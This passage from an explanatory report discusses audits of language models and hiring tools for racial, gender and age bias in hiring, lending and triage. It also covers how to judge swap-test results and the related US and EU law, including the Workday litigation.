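After fixing this, they tested 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction for consistent differences between the groups. Four combinations, all in hiring, showed significant differences after correction. In each, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50.0 per cent of the profiles with White men's names and 64.6 per cent of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates, 0.77, is below the four-fifths threshold, but it comes from only 24 invented profiles.

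Neither model showed a significant difference in lending. The test gave each model only twelve loan applications, so it could easily have missed a small gap. The result doesn't conflict with Arcuschin and colleagues, who found minority applicants up to 6 points more likely to get a loan, or with the slight advantage in Vohra and Ravikiran's lending ratings.

### Pain treatment and triage

Young and Matthews tested 17 language models in 24 set-ups and found no sign that they recommended less pain treatment for patients from racial and ethnic minorities than for White patients. Doctors in the United States do give minority patients less, so a model trained on medical writing might do the same. The tests used six cases of acute pain that Young and Matthews wrote and 50 from Q-Pain, a published set by clinicians. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or conveyed them through a name.

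None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction. A few were significant when the correction was applied within each model separately, and these favoured Black patients. For ratings of pain severity, the results are strong evidence that any gap is small. Every difference was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were within a quarter of a point.

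The evidence on strong opioids is much weaker. In their first study, with four models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients. They describe the result as no detected difference, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

The choice of model mattered more. The White man received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Differences in software and prompt format may explain part of that range.

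The first Q-Pain study conflicts with these results, probably because it tested older models. It found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Some of those differences may also have come from wording, since Yang and colleagues reran a pain test and found that paraphrasing changed GPT-2's answers too. A separate team gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real pain cases under every combination of race and sex, and likewise found no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

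Omar and colleagues (2025), however, found that models' medical decisions differed across sociodemographic labels. Explicit labels can't fully explain why their results differ from Young and Matthews's, since Young and Matthews also stated race and sex outright in one condition. The choice of labels may matter more. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Homelessness can be medically relevant, for example because it can indicate a higher risk of infection, whereas stating that a patient with a broken leg is Black adds no comparable information. The studies also tested different decisions, and a model could rate pain evenly across groups while ordering different scans for them.

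### The same model in different tests

When several tests use the same model, differences between model generations cannot explain a disagreement in their results. Llama 3.1 8B gives consistent results for race. It favoured Black-sounding names when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer, and gave White men's names the lowest scores when Morla and colleagues asked for a number.

The direction of a model's bias can differ between domains. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, but in EQUITRIAGE it gave women the less urgent rating about twice as often as men. Both tests used names, although EQUITRIAGE also stated the patient's gender. A model that favours women in hiring may therefore not favour them in lending.

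GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test, but Hoffstedde and colleagues report that it was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction on JobFair, an earlier benchmark of real anonymised résumés. The two tests used different documents and prompts, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the cause of the conflicting results is unknown. The conflict is another reason to doubt that the switch from favouring men to favouring women is simply a change between model generations.

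Whether the favored gender depends on the occupation is also unresolved. The Bocconi and Mexican studies found that men were favored for some occupations and women for others, while the Japanese study found that women were favored for every occupation tested. The studies used different languages, gender cues and occupations, any of which might explain the conflict. Testing the Japanese names and the Bocconi gender labels on the same résumés, for the same occupations, would separate some of these explanations.

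*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another résumé audit, attributes part of the confusion to studies that test a single condition and rarely confirm that they could detect bias if it existed. Vohra and Ravikiran, and Morla and colleagues, checked this by planting artificial gaps, but most of the hiring results lack such a check.

The newest model in Gao and colleagues' comparison dates from April 2026, and Morla and colleagues collected their last decisions in August, so neither test covers the models released that autumn. A bank switching to one of these newer models should run the test again, because gaps have differed greatly between models from the same developer.

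## When a shift supports a claim of biased decisions

Suppose the bank switches to a newer model, repeats the name test and finds that fewer applications pass under Black-sounding names. If seven conditions hold, this result supports a claim of biased decisions, meaning decisions that depend on a protected attribute when they should not. If one condition fails, the result usually still supports a weaker claim.

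| Condition | Claim that remains if it fails |
|---|---|
| The model read the cue as the intended group | The output responds to these names, or to this dialect or label |
| Nothing else relevant to the decision changed | The output responds to the edit as a whole |
| The shift exceeds instability and the effect of ordinary rewording | The model is unstable, or sensitive to wording |
| The direction holds across names, cues and formats | The model favours one group under the cues and formats that showed the gap |
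| The attribute should not affect the right answer | The model uses the attribute, perhaps rightly |
| The inputs resemble those in use | The model favours one group on the test's inputs |
| The shift is large enough to change decisions | The groups' scores differ, but their decisions hardly do |

Some of these weaker claims still matter. If the model gives lower scores to applicants named Jamal, Darnell or Tyrone, those applicants lose loans for no good reason, even if the model doesn't infer from the names that they are Black.

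Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Writing "the applicant is Black" on the form makes it nearly certain that the model detects the cue, but few real loan forms contain such a line. Real letters resemble the bank's inputs more closely than a template does, but editing one is more likely to change something besides race. The tester can run both kinds of test and check whether the results agree.

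### When the attribute may matter

More data can help with six of the conditions. Whether the attribute should affect the answer is a judgement about medicine, lending or law, and that judgement can differ between two decisions about the same patient.

Suppose a 30-year-old with abdominal pain needs a CT scan. If the tester changes the patient from a man to a woman, a good model should add a pregnancy test, so giving the same answer for both versions would be a mistake. If the patient has a broken wrist instead, sex should not affect whether to treat the pain. Older people are often more sensitive to strong opioids, which justifies giving an 80-year-old a lower dose than a 30-year-old but does not justify leaving the older patient in pain.

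A case is harder to judge when the attribute predicts the outcome but using it seems unfair. Suppose that, among 45-year-olds with a certain kind of chest pain, 6 in 100 men and 3 in 100 women are having a heart attack. The hospital does an urgent blood test when the risk is at least 5 in 100. A model that applies this rule will send a man for the test and make a woman with the same pain wait, and its risk estimates will be accurate for both.

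Better data might show that doctors had missed some of the women's heart attacks. The true figure for women could then be 5 in 100, and the model should send both patients for the test. But if 3 in 100 is correct, the hospital still has to decide whether to make women wait for a cheap test when a missed heart attack could kill them. The right cut-off can't be determined from heart attack statistics. The hospital could lower it to 3 in 100 for everyone, and the model would then treat the two patients the same.

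Courts have faced a similar question about pensions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from a lawsuit against the software company Workday, cites a 1982 case about a company that calculated retirement benefits for an employer. The company's mortality tables led to higher payments for men. The tables had a statistical basis, since women live longer on average, but the appeals court still held the company liable under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

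Accuracy isn't a sufficient reason for using an attribute. If it were, a bank would be justified in marking down applicants with Black-sounding names if people with those names defaulted slightly more often at the same income. But a ban on all group statistics would stop a doctor from considering age when judging the risk of a heart attack. Two questions seem to separate most of these cases: whether the attribute provides information about this person that better evidence, such as a test or a repayment record, could not, and who is harmed when the group average is wrong about the individual.

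### Recording the judgement before the test

A tester who decides what is relevant after seeing the results can explain away almost any gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues guarded against this with a registry of the differences they would accept as medically defensible. They finalized the registry in their version-controlled files on 27 June 2026, about two months before their first runs.

Each registry entry covers one attribute and one decision, and it allows a difference in one direction only. For patients who speak little English, for example, the registry allows an earlier follow-up appointment or more referrals, but not the reverse. It allows no difference in pain relief or urgency by insurance. It also allows no difference by age, because hospitals have both underrated the urgency of older patients and treated people too aggressively at the end of life, and allowing a difference in either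 direction would have hidden one of those harms.

A registry for the examples in this section might look like this.

| Attribute | Decision | Defensible difference | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Pregnancy test before an abdominal scan | Only the woman gets one | The woman gets no test |
| Sex | Urgency of abdominal pain at age 30 | The woman is more urgent | The woman is less urgent |
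| Sex | Pain relief for a broken wrist | None | Any difference |
| Age | Opioid dose at 30 and at 80 | Lower dose at 80 | No pain relief at 80 |
| Race conveyed by a name | Loan approval | None | Any difference |

Each registry entry should also record who chose the direction, when and why. The person choosing should know the field and have no stake in the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose the directions in their registry themselves, and no clinician has confirmed them. Where experts disagree, the tester can record both views and report the result under each.

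A registry entry that specifies only the direction of an acceptable shift can allow shifts that are too large. A model that referred every patient with limited English to a specialist would pass the registry's check, although many of those referrals would waste the patient's time. The entry could also set a maximum difference.

Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to have clinicians list the acceptable actions for each case. They would then calculate a flip rate using only the pairs in which both actions are acceptable, which would separate the effect of the patient's group from medical error. They have not calculated it, because only one clinician had reviewed the four draft lists, and two were outside her specialty. This rate would leave out the worst flips, in which one version of the patient gets acceptable care and the other does not, so the tester should count those separately.

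### An invented report of a name effect

Suppose a consultancy tests another lender's model and publishes its findings under the headline "Lender's AI discriminates against Black borrowers". The consultants took 2,000 personal-loan forms that the lender had received the previous year and ran each one with a White-sounding name and again with a Black-sounding one, using the lender's own settings and cut-off. They used 20 names per group and matched the groups for the age and social class the names suggest.

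In 110 pairs the model approved only the version with the White-sounding name, and in 60 only the version with the Black-sounding name. The gap is 50/2,000, or 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Allowing for variation between names widens the interval to between 0.7 and 4.3. The consultants also report these checks:

- When asked, the model gave the intended race for 92 per cent of the White-sounding names and 84 per cent of the Black-sounding ones.
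- Rerunning identical forms changed 8.0 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.5 per cent for the name swap.
- A harmless rewording of the job description moved the approval rate by 0.1 points (interval −1.1 to 1.3).
- When the form stated the applicant's race and gave no name, the gap was 0.2 points in favour of Black applicants (interval −1.0 to 1.4).

The test used real forms, and a word-by-word comparison found that only the names changed. The model associated most of the names with the intended race. The flip rate is barely above the instability floor, but clearly more of the flips go against applicants with Black-sounding names, and neither chance nor the rewording explains that difference. The shift changed decisions, and a name is not a good reason to refuse a loan.

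However, the shift did not have the same direction across cues. The results for names and for stated race differ by 2.7 points, more than chance would easily produce. The model may have learned to adjust its decisions when a form mentions race outright, or the names may still convey something besides race. The report's results don't distinguish these explanations, so its claim should be limited to names, and to personal loans because the consultants tested no mortgages. The test measured the model's decisions, which can differ from the lender's final ones because staff review every refusal and reverse some.

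The strongest conclusion the report permits is roughly this:

> On personal-loan forms like the previous year's, the lender's model approves the same application about 2.5 percentage points less often under a Black-sounding name than under a White-sounding name that suggests a similar age and class. The lender has no good reason to treat the names differently. Stating the applicant's race did not produce a similar gap, and the effect on final decisions is unknown.

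This is a claim of biased decisions, but a narrower one than the headline. The consultants could not also claim that the lender refused 50 Black applicants because of their race, because the 50 is a net figure from pairs of edited forms, and many of the individual flips were random. The report also does not show that the lender approves Black applicants less often than White ones.

### Bias without a shift

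A model can also pass a perfect swap test and still be biased. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a widely used health algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. The algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The bias arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

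*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found racial disparities in a hiring tool that uses neither names nor résumés. The company pymetrics had applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of the client's current employees from that of other people. It then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The Stanford-led team obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from 2018 to 2022.

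Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of those from White applicants and 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, and the company's own researchers had also found no problem in pooled data. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having *adverse impact* if a group's ratio fell below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

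| Group | Positions with adverse impact (%) | Share of the group's applications sent to them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.6 | 25.9 |
| Asian applicants | 5.3 | 14.7 |

If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most-favoured group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial bias. It gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

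| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both | 150 of 300 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

One small flaw in the study's method is that it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. This makes chance differences look larger, much as the range of six groups' scores misled Morla and colleagues at first. But the same calculation showed adverse impact against White applicants in only 0.5 per cent of positions, so the flaw can't explain most of the result for Black applicants. Missing data are a bigger limitation, because only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race. This left many positions with too few people to test, so Bommasani and colleagues think their figures are too low.

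The study by Bommasani and colleagues provides different evidence from a swap test because nobody changed the applicants' race or any signal of it. It compares real applicants, who may have played the games differently for reasons that matter to the job. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predict performance. Stanford HAI's article says that the system "discriminated" at these positions, but Bommasani and colleagues write more cautiously that adverse impact can justify an investigation without making the employer's conduct illegal.

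The study covers every route from race to the recommendation, including unidentified proxies. A swap test could hardly do this for a record of gameplay. A tester could change someone's reaction time and see whether the score changed, but nobody knows how that person would have played as a member of another race. Bommasani and colleagues ran a different counterfactual test, which changed the job but not the applicant. They scored 939 applicants on 495 models to see how they would have fared in other jobs.

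The study also suggests a reason not to dismiss small shifts. Some of the pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce. If several lenders use the same model, an applicant who is denied a loan because of their name may be denied the next one for the same reason.

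### Unequal treatment and unequal impact in US law

US employment law distinguishes unequal treatment (disparate treatment) from unequal impact (disparate impact). Loans fall under other statutes, but the same distinction separates a swap test from a comparison of approval rates.

In the Workday case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. He says one rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He had not put his race or age on the applications, but his résumé included a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995. In its 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred his race and age from these details. It also held that a software company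 can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it the job of rejecting candidates.

To claim unequal treatment, Mobley had to allege that he belonged to a protected group, was qualified and was rejected, and that similar people outside the group fared better or other circumstances suggested discrimination. He also had to allege facts suggesting intent. The court dismissed this claim because he had not done so, and it added that knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

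A swap test compares two applicants who differ only in the cue, which is a much closer comparison than most plaintiffs can find. It is not enough to prove intent, because a model's response to a name does not obviously reflect what its owner intended, and how courts will treat such evidence remains unclear. Evidence that a company knew of a name effect and kept using the model would presumably help a plaintiff, but under the court's reasoning, knowledge alone may not be enough.

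A plaintiff claiming disparate impact doesn't have to show intent, but must show a significant disparity between groups, a specific practice, and a causal link between them. The court let Mobley's claim proceed, although at that stage he only had to make it plausible. A swap test can't establish the disparity, which requires the outcomes of real applicants, as in the pymetrics study. It can help with the causal link by showing which inputs the model responds to, and it can help identify a less discriminatory alternative. If removing names closes part of the gap and the predictions stay as accurate, the employer will find it harder to argue that it needs the names.

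The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) has since provisionally allowed applicants over forty to pursue the age claim together. In 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants can bring claims of unequal impact by age, although HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had held the opposite. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also let claims under California law go ahead that June. She allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools infer ill health from proxies such as medical leave. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

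Another ruling, in May 2026, allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Plaintiffs may therefore need tests by outsiders, who often can't reproduce the exact settings and documents an employer uses. The court also reminded both sides that even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence of unequal impact (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

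Federal agencies are now less likely to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of unequal impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order has not stopped private lawsuits such as Mobley's.

### Audits in New York and the EU

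New York City's Local Law 144 requires impact ratios for automated hiring tools, so an employer can't comply by running a swap test instead, though the test is still useful for finding out why a ratio is low. The required audit can miss problems too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers, and this kind of merging hid the pymetrics disparities. They recommend calculating the ratios for each position. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

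The EU AI Act covers more systems and classes those used for hiring and credit assessment as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess whether the systems comply with the Act before selling them, and monitor them afterwards. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't specify perturbation tests for any of these tasks.

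These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the date for hiring and credit systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Those standards could call for perturbation tests, but a bank can't assume that they will or that such tests would be enough.

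The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This matters more for comparing approval rates than for swapping names. A bank can put invented names on its forms without knowing any customer's race, but it can't compare how often it approves Black and White customers unless it knows or estimates their race.
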